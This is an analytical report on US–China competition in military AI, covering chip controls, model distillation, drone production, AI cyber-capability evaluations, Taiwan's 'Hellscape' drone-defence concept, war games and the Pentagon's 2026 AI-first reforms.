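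American policy has also been inconsistent, restricting chip exports to China while allowing some sales. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but no chips had arrived by the time of The Cipher Brief's article because Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese suppliers. The export controls had given Beijing a reason to build up those suppliers, and it did not want them to lose customers.

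The controls should hinder the PLA most with the largest models and with running thousands of AI agents at once, and much less with a small image-recognition model that fits in a drone.

### Distillation

Chinese developers can save computing power through distillation, which here means training a "student" model on the answers of an American "teacher" model. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

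Both examples come from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. It cannot copy everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs chips.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The delays at Zhipu give some support to the American view. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times said that Zhipu's next model had been held up partly by American companies' safeguards against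 distillation, which implies that Zhipu still needs it. Chips were another cause of the delay.

A developer that depends on distillation will also tend to stay behind, because it has to wait for someone else to release a stronger model. The Shanghai researchers warned about this themselves. An American company can lengthen the wait by not releasing its best model to the public.

### Drones and components

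China's advantage is in manufacturing. The Shenzhen company DJI sells most of the world's small commercial drones, and Chinese factories produce most of the motors, batteries and magnets used in other countries' drones. In October 2024 Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration its customers to one battery per drone.

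Outsiders can't tell how many military drones China could build in a war, so they tend to look at its civilian industry. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web (2026), which drew the figure from Stanford's index. Part of the difference is that China has more factories. Still, a country with that many automated factories and electronics suppliers could replace lost drones much faster than one that has to import their batteries.

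This advantage matters most in a long war fought at short range. A typical small quadcopter flies for about half an hour and could not cross the Taiwan Strait. Larger drones that could cross it cost more and take longer to build, and DJI's sales figures are weak evidence of how many of those China can produce.

### Speed of military adoption

No equivalent of the Arena score measures how quickly a military adopts AI. Public evidence favours the United States, which has used Maven in real operations, but the PLA's secrecy makes the comparison uneven.

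The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* argues that China is the stronger competitor here because military-civil fusion lets Beijing take a commercial technique, buy it for the PLA and spread it through follow-on contracts. Its main evidence is CSET's count of contract awards, which does not show that soldiers use what the PLA buys.

Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon struggles to turn prototypes into systems troops trust. A military system needs clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who may use it, and it has to connect to older equipment. The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI provides models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so a unit that loses its connection can't use them, while a weaker model running on a laptop would keep working.

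### Two theories of how technology becomes power

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who can adopt a military innovation depends on its financial cost and how much an organisation has to change to use it. If the main obstacle is money, rich countries can catch up quickly. An innovation that disrupts careers, training and command is harder to copy, and whoever adopts it first can stay ahead for a long time. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but its navy continued to use aircraft mainly to support battleships. The American and Japanese navies made carriers the centre of the fleet, and few others could follow.

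Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He expected commercially developed AI to spread quickly between militaries, so the first to use it would have only a short lead. He expected military AI with no civilian counterpart to spread more slowly.

Both the United States and China can afford military AI, and private companies have paid for most of the development, so by Horowitz's theory any advantage should come from how well each military can reorganise. The American military is large, old and successful, and many of its officers have built their careers on piloted aircraft and big ships. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of two thousand, somebody has to give up the other posts. But the American military also gives junior officers considerable freedom to experiment, and it has fought recently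 enough to know which of its methods fail. Beijing can order the PLA to reorganise, and did so on a large scale in 2015 and 2016, but it has much more trouble getting officers to report that a new system doesn't work. The theory therefore suggests a modest advantage for the United States, provided that its military can overcome its own resistance to change.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country powerful by spreading through many of its industries over several decades, and that where the technology was invented matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, one of the most advanced industries of the day, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this was because the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who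 put machine tools to use in one industry after another.

Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing than at spreading its inventions, which would favour the United States. Some newer evidence points the other way. Beijing encourages distillation partly to make AI cheap enough for ordinary factories, according to documents Reuters reviewed, and the free distribution of open-weight models has the same effect. The United States ranks 24th in the world in civilian AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent for Singapore, in the Stanford figures that The Cipher Brief cites. A ranking that puts Singapore so far above the United States is a poor guide to military strength, but it suggests that inventing a technology does not ensure its wide use.

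Ding's theory is about change over decades, so it is of little use for assessing a war in 2027. Horowitz's is more useful for the next few years, because an army can reorganise faster than an economy can.

### Can the faster adopter win with a weaker model?

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The slower military loses its lead in models once its extra delay in adopting them exceeds that lead. Suppose that American models are seven months ahead, but the Pentagon takes 36 months to get a model into use and the PLA takes 24 (both delays are invented for illustration). American troops would then have a three-year-old model. Chinese troops would have a two-year-old model equivalent to an American one from 31 months ago, which would put them five months ahead.

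The argument works best for jobs in which a slightly better model makes only a slight difference, such as sorting images or forecasting the need for spare parts. It assumes that the gap is small and steady, but far more advanced AI might change that. Estes adds that the models must first be "good enough" for the job.

A model can look close to the leaders and still not be good enough for cyber operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in Arena's test of front-end coding (writing the parts of websites that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The same month, British and American government testers examined whether it could exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved an attacker's best result, which is to run any code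 they like on the victim's machine, while the most capable American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, which took 32 steps to take over completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all of these scores probably overstate how well the models would do against a defended network.

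Cyber units also avoid most of the delay that makes a lead in models useless in other parts of the military, because they do not have to retrain brigades or fit new computers to vehicles. If both countries can start using a new model within weeks, the one with the better model keeps nearly all of its lead.

That lead may not last long, though. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which had announced the first model with this ability, Mythos Preview, five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making Chinese models look dangerous, but others have reached similar conclusions about the timing. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts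 GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models were between six and ten months behind in cyber in 2025, and that the lag has since shrunk to between four and seven months.

GLM-5.3 cannot yet carry out cyberattacks reliably. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But weaker models are enough for some targets. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

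Even a five-month lead can have lasting effects. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those they repaired before GLM-5.3 came out could not be exploited with it. A military with the same head start could have used such flaws to enter an opponent's networks and leave hidden access behind. That access could be decisive in a war only if the flaws were in important systems, such as those that move ammunition or carry orders, and the access stayed hidden until the fighting began.

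## Why rebuild defence around AI, and would it help in a war over Taiwan?

If a military can win by adopting AI faster, even with a slightly weaker model, then the United States should worry about how its armed forces buy, test and organise. Advocates of an AI-first force start from this concern and want the Pentagon to design its units, budgets and operations around AI instead of adding AI to what it already has.

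A war over Taiwan is the main test of the case for rebuilding US defence around AI, and the evidence supports part of that case. Large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons would probably make an invasion much harder, especially if they were already on the island when the war began. But they would need conventional missiles and air defences alongside them, and most would need only fairly simple software. There is much less evidence that faster, AI-assisted decisions would decide the outcome.

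### The argument for an AI-first force

The advocates differ in emphasis, but their case comes down to four premises:

1. The side that makes good decisions faster usually wins.
2. Many cheap systems beat a few expensive ones.
3. Military software has to change every week or so, because the enemy keeps adapting.
4. The Pentagon's present organisation and budgets prevent all three.

The Pentagon can just buy more AI and drones if the fourth premise is false, but otherwise it must also change as an institution or the money will be wasted.

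The first premise concerns the kill chain, the series of steps between sensor and weapon. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), proposed that AI take over some of these steps and link many sensors with many weapons at once. Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had made a similar argument in *The Kill Chain* (2020). He proposed judging a military more by how quickly it can understand a situation, decide and act than by how many ships and aircraft it owns.

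The second premise is mostly about prices. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024), Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer until 2023, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, give the example of a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using video from its camera. It can cost as little as $500, and ten can immobilise a Russian tank worth $10 million. The Pentagon has since adopted much the same argument. In May 2026 Owen West, who directs its Defense Innovation Unit, told Congress that American forces were winning every engagement but "losing on the cost exchange", as IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul* reports.

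Radio jamming in Ukraine illustrates the third premise. A pilot who loses the radio link loses the drone, so Ukrainian developers added software called pixel-lock. The pilot picks a target while the link still works, and the drone then follows that patch of the image by itself. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) points out that more expensive weapons have used the technique since the 1970s. Ukraine quickly put it into cheap drones to deal with jamming. An army that had bought its drones under a ten-year contract might have waited years for the same change.

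Milley and Schmidt criticise the Pentagon's ten-year purchasing cycles. They add that five large contractors received over 30 percent of its contract money in 2022, and that companies backed by venture capital received less than 1 percent the next year. They want shorter contracts, more suppliers and more independence for small units. The commission complained of an "Industrial Age mentality" that treats war as a contest between massed forces and large platforms. Grossman and Goldman describe a less obvious obstacle, which is that one military organisation often runs the computers, another builds the models and a third has to use them, so a good model can fail at either handover.

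Schmidt chaired the commission and then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. In 2023 the project published Offset-X, a strategy that called for dispersed, networked forces in which people and machines fight together, and for treating software as a main source of military advantage.

Several of these people could profit if the Pentagon took their advice. Schmidt has long invested in defence technology companies, as he and Milley disclose in their article. Brose went to work for Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The commission included executives from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain U.S. dominance*, the Google and Microsoft commissioners abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, but the chapter on warfare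 was not one of them. The companies that build jets and warships have just as strong an interest in the opposite conclusion, so it makes more sense to check the argument's premises than to judge it by who would profit.

Advocates state the third premise most loosely. Grossman and Goldman favour rapid updates, but they do not think a military needs the newest model. They would rather have good data and a model that is good enough to use in a working system, and they note that small, specialised models found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. A weekly update can fix a weakness, but frequent updates leave less time for testing, so a new weakness can go unnoticed until the software is in use. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, worry that competition is already making the armed forces less willing to evaluate AI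 thoroughly.

### Does quantity beat quality?

The classic mathematical argument for the second premise is the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Under this law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Doubling the number of units therefore makes a force four times as strong, while doubling each unit's effectiveness makes it only twice as strong.

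Suppose that 100 advanced armed drones fight 200 ordinary ones, and that each advanced drone destroys enemies four times as fast. The two forces are evenly matched. If an ordinary drone destroys an average of 0.01 enemies a minute and an advanced one destroys 0.04, then in the first minute the ordinary drones destroy two advanced ones and the advanced drones destroy four ordinary ones, so each side loses 2 percent of its force. A force's strength depends on the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also loses a smaller share of itself with each loss. The two strengths here are therefore equal, since 4 × 100² = 200² = 40,000. If there were 250 ordinary drones, they would win with 150 left, because 250² − 200² = 150².

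Each advanced drone is therefore worth two ordinary ones, even though it is four times as effective. If it costs more than twice as much, the money would be better spent on the ordinary kind. By the same reasoning, a ship that costs ten times as much as another has to be a hundred times as effective to justify its price.

Lanchester's law applies only when every unit can see the enemy and shoot at it. If both sides are firing blindly into an area, or only a few units can fight at a time, a side's strength is its units' effectiveness multiplied by their number. The advanced drones would then be ahead by 400 to 200 and win with 50 left. A drone that cannot reach the battle adds nothing to its side's strength under either formula.

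The law also assumes continuous fire, like that of machine guns or tanks. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) explains that missiles and attack drones arrive in salvos instead, and that the defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed a different model for salvos, in which the number of hits equals the number of weapons that would have struck minus the number the defender stops.

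In an invented example, ten ships can each stop eight incoming drones, and two hits put a ship out of action. A salvo of 80 drones does no damage. A salvo of 100, only 25 percent larger, scores 20 hits, which could disable the whole fleet if they were evenly spread.

Hughes's model fits a drone attack on a fleet much better than Lanchester's. It still supports buying large numbers of cheap weapons, since the attacker needs enough to exhaust the defences. But a country that buys slightly too few may get almost nothing for its money. Hughes also found that a weaker, dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger fleet of fewer ships if it fired the first effective salvo.

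### The cost of stopping a drone

A cost exchange compares what one side spends to destroy something with what the other side spent on it. American troops have at times used interceptors costing millions of dollars to shoot down drones worth about $50,000, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats*. If each interceptor costs $2 million, a cautious reading of "millions", and hits every time, the defender spends $40 for every dollar the attacker spent. Firing two interceptors at each drone to be safe raises the ratio to 80 to 1.

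According to Milley and Schmidt, the whole drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 cost Iran at most $100 million. The United States and Israel spent more than $2 billion to stop it, at least 20 times as much.

These ratios depend on the defender using expensive missiles. Ukraine has used an interceptor drone called the Surveyor against Russian attack drones. Each Surveyor costs about $15,000, according to *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A defender using one Surveyor against a $50,000 drone spends 30 cents for each dollar the attacker spends, and would still break even if only three interceptors in ten hit. Laser-guided rockets, at $15,000 to $20,000 each, give a similar result. But the Surveyor's top speed is 175 miles an hour, which is too slow to catch a cruise missile.

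The cost exchange also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. A $2 million missile is a bargain if it saves a warship and its crew. The price becomes a problem when attacks continue for weeks, because factories take a long time to replace expensive missiles. In a war over Taiwan, cheap drones could exhaust the missiles on Chinese ships, but they could also exhaust those defending American bases. The second premise therefore supports buying cheap weapons and cheap defences, and it applies equally to both sides.

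### Filling the strait with drones

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Thousands of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft would attack as soon as China's fleet began to cross, according to the Taipei Times. Paparo wanted them to make the PLA "utterly miserable for a month" (quoted in Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy's 'Hellscape' in Detail*) while the rest of his forces arrived, but he did not expect them to win the war. Many of the drones were to come from the Replicator programme.

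Distance is a serious problem for an American version of this plan. Unless US troops are already on Taiwan, their drones have to fly or sail a long way, and long-range drones cost more, so the Pentagon can afford fewer of them. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore propose that Taiwan run the Hellscape itself, and they divide it into four layers.

| Layer | Distance from shore | Main weapons | Purpose |
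| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer | 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles | Damage ships and use up their interceptors |
| Middle | 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, medium-range attack drones | Slow and scatter the landing craft |
| Final run | 5 km to the shore | Small drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy the landing craft |
| Beach | The shoreline | Small drones, mines, armed ground robots | Pin down the troops who land |

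Taiwan would hide its launchers and accept the damage from the opening bombardment rather than try to stop it, then wait for the fleet. Once the ships were within range, drones would attack any they met, without picking out the most valuable. That would waste weapons on minor ships and decoys, but nobody would have to send the drones new orders through Chinese jamming.

Even without sinking a ship, a drone with a small warhead can wreck its radar and radios and keep it out of action for days, and China has few ships to spare. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, the Chinese navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the more than 156,000 the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy. China's ships would have to cross repeatedly, so damaging one on its first trip also prevents its later ones.

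Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that one raid in the outer layer, using 100 long-range attack drones and 50 Harpoons (American anti-ship cruise missiles), could damage about ten ships. The drones alone would probably hit two or three. China has more than 140 major surface warships, as well as landing ships and civilian ferries, so Taiwan would need many such raids.

In this calculation, Hellscape relies heavily on conventional missiles. Taiwan has bought 400 Harpoons. If it launched 50 at a time and every raid went equally well, it could carry out eight raids and damage about 80 ships. The real number could be lower, because China would be destroying launchers, or higher, because the Chinese ships would be running out of interceptors. Drones should help by drawing fire, but the figure of ten damaged ships per raid is for drones and Harpoons together. Judging what the drones add would require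 comparing that figure with the result of firing the same 50 Harpoons without drones.

Taiwan would also need air defences. Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that China could fly at least 100 fighter sorties over the island every two hours, looking for launchers. They want Taiwan to keep its mobile anti-aircraft missiles hidden and fire them mainly when its crews are about to attack the ships.

Little of this requires advanced AI. The underwater drones could count passing ships and explode beneath a later one, as a mine can. The small drones near the beach would use pixel-lock. The long-range drones need more, because they have to navigate without satellite signals and find a ship by themselves, but even that requires nothing close to a frontier model. Hellscape strongly supports the second premise but gives little evidence about the first, since Taiwan would mostly attack everything instead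 of trying to make clever decisions quickly.

### Would Taiwan build it?

Taiwan's factories can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, according to figures that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite. The government's target is 180,000 a year by 2028, while Ukraine makes about 200,000 a month. Taiwan avoids Chinese parts, which raises its costs, and its military still treats drones mainly as scouts.

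Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, doubts that Taiwan will change course. In the Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*, he argues that fighter jets and submarines show the world that Taiwan is a state like any other in a way that a stockpile of drones does not. Taiwan's two main parties also disagree about how threatening China is, and older Taiwanese remember martial law and may not want their island to become an armed camp.

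Hutto also raises a problem of morale. In survey research from 2024, most Taiwanese who had confidence in their military were willing to fight. People with little confidence were less willing, especially if they did not expect American troops to come. A plan for Taiwan to fight alone could therefore weaken the public resolve it depends on. Hutto concludes that something like Hellscape could work if the United States firmly committed to defending the island, but Pettyjohn and Campbell were trying to avoid depending on such a commitment.

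His objections are political, and politics can change quickly when people are frightened. But Taiwan's military took about a decade to accept the earlier "porcupine" strategy of small, mobile weapons, and it still spends most of its budget on large ones.

### What war games have found

CSIS published the best-known unclassified war game on Taiwan in January 2023. It set the war in 2026 and played it 24 times with different assumptions. China failed to take the island in most of these games, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The result depended on four conditions. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, Taiwan's ground forces had to hold out, and they had to have their weapons before the war began, because the fighting would prevent the kind of resupply Ukraine has received. The United States also had to be able to use its bases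 in Japan and have plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles.

The missiles did most of the damage to the Chinese fleet. The CSIS team used forces the two sides were likely to have by 2026, so it did not test an AI-first force. But its results suggest that the Pentagon would be making a mistake if it neglected missiles to pay for AI.

Cheap drones could help locate ships for missiles to strike. A 2020 RAND report concluded that hundreds of networked, low-cost drones could guide American missiles to an invasion fleet, according to CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024). The War Zone's *Massive drone swarm over strait decisive in Taiwan conflict wargames* reports that simulations RAND ran with the US Air Force favoured large numbers of small, inexpensive, pilotless aircraft that share data. Using drones this way would support the first premise as well as the second, because it would shorten the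 time between finding a ship and firing at it.

The CNAS researchers ran their own tabletop exercise. It was designed to come up with ways of using drones, so it could not show who would win. They combined it with studies of drone warfare in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine and concluded that China was better placed to use drones over Taiwan than either the United States or Taiwan, because it was nearby and already had a large and varied fleet. They also concluded that drones alone would not win the war for the United States.

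A later report, CNAS (2025), drew on another US–China war game and recent fighting in the Middle East, and found the United States unprepared to defend itself against drones. An article in Small Wars Journal adds that massed Chinese drone attacks could overwhelm dispersed American forces and that the United States "could lose a war over Taiwan" as a result.

All of these results depend on numbers the designers had to assume, such as how often a missile hits and how many drones would be lost to jamming. The CSIS results are more convincing than most because the team varied its assumptions and the main conclusion usually held. To support their case, advocates need a war game that repeatedly tests a fully AI-first American force against the PLA and compares it with the present force at the same cost, but no public war game has yet done this.

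### Jamming, weather and missile stocks

Jamming would affect the layers of a Hellscape differently. Near the beach, a soldier could see a landing craft from about five kilometres away, choose it as the target and let pixel-lock guide the drone to it. At 80 kilometres there would be no soldier watching and perhaps no radio link, so the drone would have to tell a troop ship from a decoy on its own. China's maritime militia could use metal reflectors, false radio signals and false heat sources as decoys. Better onboard AI would help the drone tell them apart, and this is probably where it would add most to the plan.

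Jamming is harder to avoid for a force that relies on coordination. Small Wars Journal's *Killer Drones* (2026) summarises a dilemma described by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington: cheap drones force troops to spread out, but dispersed troops need more data links, which the enemy can attack. A faster kill chain is therefore a fragile advantage if it depends on links to a distant headquarters. Hellscape avoids some of this danger by doing without real-time orders.

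The Taiwan Strait is often rough, and a small drone boat that works well in a harbour may be useless in high waves. But the PLA would also need good weather for its landing craft, and that would usually be good weather for drones too. Mist on a calm sea might be the worst combination for Taiwan, because landing craft could cross while the drones' cameras showed very little.

Both advocates and sceptics worry about US missile stocks. In the CSIS war games, the United States ran out of its best long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. Drones could make a small stock last longer by exhausting the Chinese fleet's defences before the missiles arrive. But they cannot replace the missiles, which are faster and carry larger warheads, so money for drones should not come from the missile budget.

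CNAS suggests storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan in peacetime, because moving them there after a war began would be slow and dangerous. This would solve much of the problem of distance for American forces, but CNAS acknowledges that American weapons on the island could provoke China.

Greggo (2024), in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine US strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, goes further and calls Hellscape a "shaky attempt at deterrence". A commander who explains how the United States would fight for Taiwan makes it harder for Washington to stay vague about whether it would fight at all, although a plan cannot deter anyone if it is kept secret.

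### Could China copy it?

China could copy almost any cheap weapon that the United States introduced, and could probably produce it in larger numbers. CNAS cites Ukraine as a warning, because Ukrainians pioneered many of the new uses of drones, but Russia adapted and increased production beyond what Ukraine could match. Scharre (2026), a military technology analyst, argues that the United States will not have the lasting lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons.

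This is a serious objection to promises of American dominance. It does less damage to the case for defending Taiwan, because China would have to move tens of thousands of people across the strait and then supply them, while Taiwan and the United States would only have to stop enough of the ships. If both sides had equally good drones, the crossing would still be more dangerous than it is today.

China could also use its drones to hunt for Taiwanese launchers, protect its ships and attack American airbases. Copying cheap interceptors might help China more than copying attack drones. If its ships carried hundreds of interceptors, the 100 drones in the raid Pettyjohn and Campbell describe might fail to exhaust the fleet's defences. Taiwan would then have to send larger salvos or find another way past the defences.

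### Stephen Biddle and the limits of new weapons

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, rejects the idea that new technology has revolutionised warfare. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he argued that skilled armies have survived ever deadlier weapons since the First World War by dispersing, using cover and concealment, and coordinating infantry, armour and artillery. These methods greatly reduce the damage from weapons that would devastate troops who used none of them. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, he listed six inventions whose effects military thinkers of the time had overestimated, including dynamite, the torpedo and the atom bomb.

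*Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Biddle, 2023) applied the theory to drones. Biddle accepted that the US military has to keep adapting but thought the war offered a weak case for "dramatic, discontinuous change". According to a summary by his colleagues at the Saltzman Institute, he argued that both armies had adjusted their methods, and that the war's results resembled those of the world wars much more closely than its equipment resembled theirs.

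Others have since made similar points. Two writers in War on the Rocks, revising their earlier views, suggest that drones may seem dominant because the armies facing them are bad at manoeuvre. They cite a historian's remark that the age of cavalry was really an age of bad infantry. HKS Student Policy Review's *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning Some of the Wrong Lessons from Ukraine* replies to Milley and Schmidt that anti-aircraft and anti-tank weapons followed the first military aircraft and tanks. Mandle (2026) thinks small drones are part of the longer information revolution, though fully autonomous ones might yet amount to something more.

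Milley and Schmidt's historical example is closer to Biddle's view than it first appears, because it is about skill as much as technology. They point out that every advanced country had tanks, aircraft and radios before the Second World War, and that Germany did best at first because it combined them in a new way. Germany eventually lost to countries that learned its methods and produced more.

Biddle's theory applies less well to ships in the strait, because landing craft in open water can't hide in a wood or dig a trench as infantry can. In a 2016 article on war in the western Pacific, Biddle and Ivan Oelrich argued that modern sensors work much better against targets over open sea than against targets on land. By that reasoning, drones and missiles should be most effective while the fleet is crossing, and less so once Chinese troops have reached Taiwan's towns and mountains. Taiwan's launch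 crews should also have an advantage, because they would be hiding on land while they fired at ships.

Since Biddle wrote in August 2023, both sides in Ukraine have built drones in far greater numbers. Davis, who disagrees with Biddle's interpretation, thinks drones have made it dangerous to gather a large force within their range, so armies must spread out, concentrate briefly to take an objective and spread out again. Biddle would find the advice to disperse familiar. They disagree mostly over whether an army that has to operate this way needs new institutions or better training.

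### Cheap prediction and human judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay challenge the first premise. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as recognising that a grey shape in a satellite image is a landing ship. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether sinking that ship is worth the risk of killing civilians on a ferry next to it.

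AI makes prediction easier, which increases demand for the things people use along with predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore conclude that a military with a lot of AI will need better data and more good judgement than it did before. How useful the AI is will depend on the task.

| | Plenty of relevant data | Little or unreliable data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear goal | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
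| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

A long-range drone in the outer layer of a Hellscape belongs in the top right. Its goal is clear, but nobody has recordings of a real Chinese invasion fleet with its decoys and jammers. Supplying spare parts to the launch crews belongs in the top left. Deciding whether to attack ports on the Chinese mainland belongs in the bottom right, and a faster computer would not make that decision easier.

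Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect an intelligent enemy to adapt. If American software becomes good at recognising landing ships, the PLA can send its troops in car ferries. It could also feed the software false data. Or it could blockade the island and put political pressure on Taiwan instead of invading, leaving a force that is very good at destroying an invasion fleet to face a different kind of war.

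An advocate could reply that finding ships in time is most of the problem, and that staff who spend less time on it have more time for judgement. AI has also improved a great deal since 2020. Language-model agents can now draft plans and compare options, tasks that Goldfarb and Lindsay say people and machines should share. But even with better planning software, a government must still decide what it is willing to risk.

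Their theory also has implications for how a military should organise itself. Where commanders can specify in advance exactly when a machine should act, AI lets them keep decisions at the top, as the PLA's leaders would like. Otherwise, people lower down have to make more decisions, and need to understand both the politics of the situation and the weaknesses of the software. Milley and Schmidt also call for small units whose leaders can act alone, though for different reasons. In a Hellscape, many of those leaders would be Taiwanese soldiers cut off from their headquarters, in a military that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe as short of people and unevenly trained.

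## What has the Pentagon changed so far?

In 2026 the Pentagon adopted much of what the advocates had proposed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to rebuild its work around AI, demanded that AI suppliers accept any lawful use of their products, and announced a new command for uncrewed warfare. These orders have changed rules and responsibilities more than forces. Nearly all the money for the largest drone programme depends on a bill that Congress may not pass, and the new command is not due to start work until October 2027.

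### Buying cheap drones

Replicator was the Pentagon's first big attempt to buy cheap drones quickly. Kathleen Hicks promised thousands within two years, but press reports at the deadline in August 2025 put deliveries in the hundreds. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Trump administration set up, has since absorbed most of the programme, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference in September 2026 that all its systems are classified, so outsiders can't count what it has delivered.

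Special forces soldiers at an exercise in Alabama also told Marks they were using six to eight different systems, each requiring different skills. Buying more drones could make this problem worse. Marks wants the force to pick one or two systems, which is hard to reconcile with the advocates' call for many suppliers and constant change. Common controls could allow that variety without retraining soldiers whenever the drone changed, and Marks's group is trying to set standards for them.

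The Drone Dominance programme, which began in December 2025, buys small, expendable attack drones for infantry. The Pentagon originally planned to spend about $1 billion over four rounds, in which soldiers would fly the competing drones and the best would win orders. From the first round to the last, the number of winning companies would fall from 12 to 5, the order would grow from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price would drop from $5,000 per drone to $2,300. Like other small drones, they could help defend Taiwan only if they were already on the island.

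In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed weapons and defences against them, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. Less than three months later he announced a command for uncrewed warfare.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out his AI strategy in a six-page memorandum that the Department of War (2026) sent to its senior leaders and commanders on 9 January. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), it was one of three memoranda on technology that day, and Hegseth gave a speech about them on 12 January.

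The strategy aims for an "AI-first" force, which Hegseth distinguished from one that adds AI to its existing work. Staff should redesign tasks the way they would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time. For example, a headquarters might send its commander a written summary of enemy movements every morning. Adding AI could mean having a chatbot draft the summary. An AI-first headquarters might drop the summary and let the commander query the data at any hour, though somebody would still have to check the answers.

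Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to lead the way.

| Project | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better AI-based simulations of war |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons "in hours not years" |
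| Project Grant | Deter opponents through "dynamic pressure", a phrase the memorandum leaves unexplained |
| GenAI.mil | Give all staff access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

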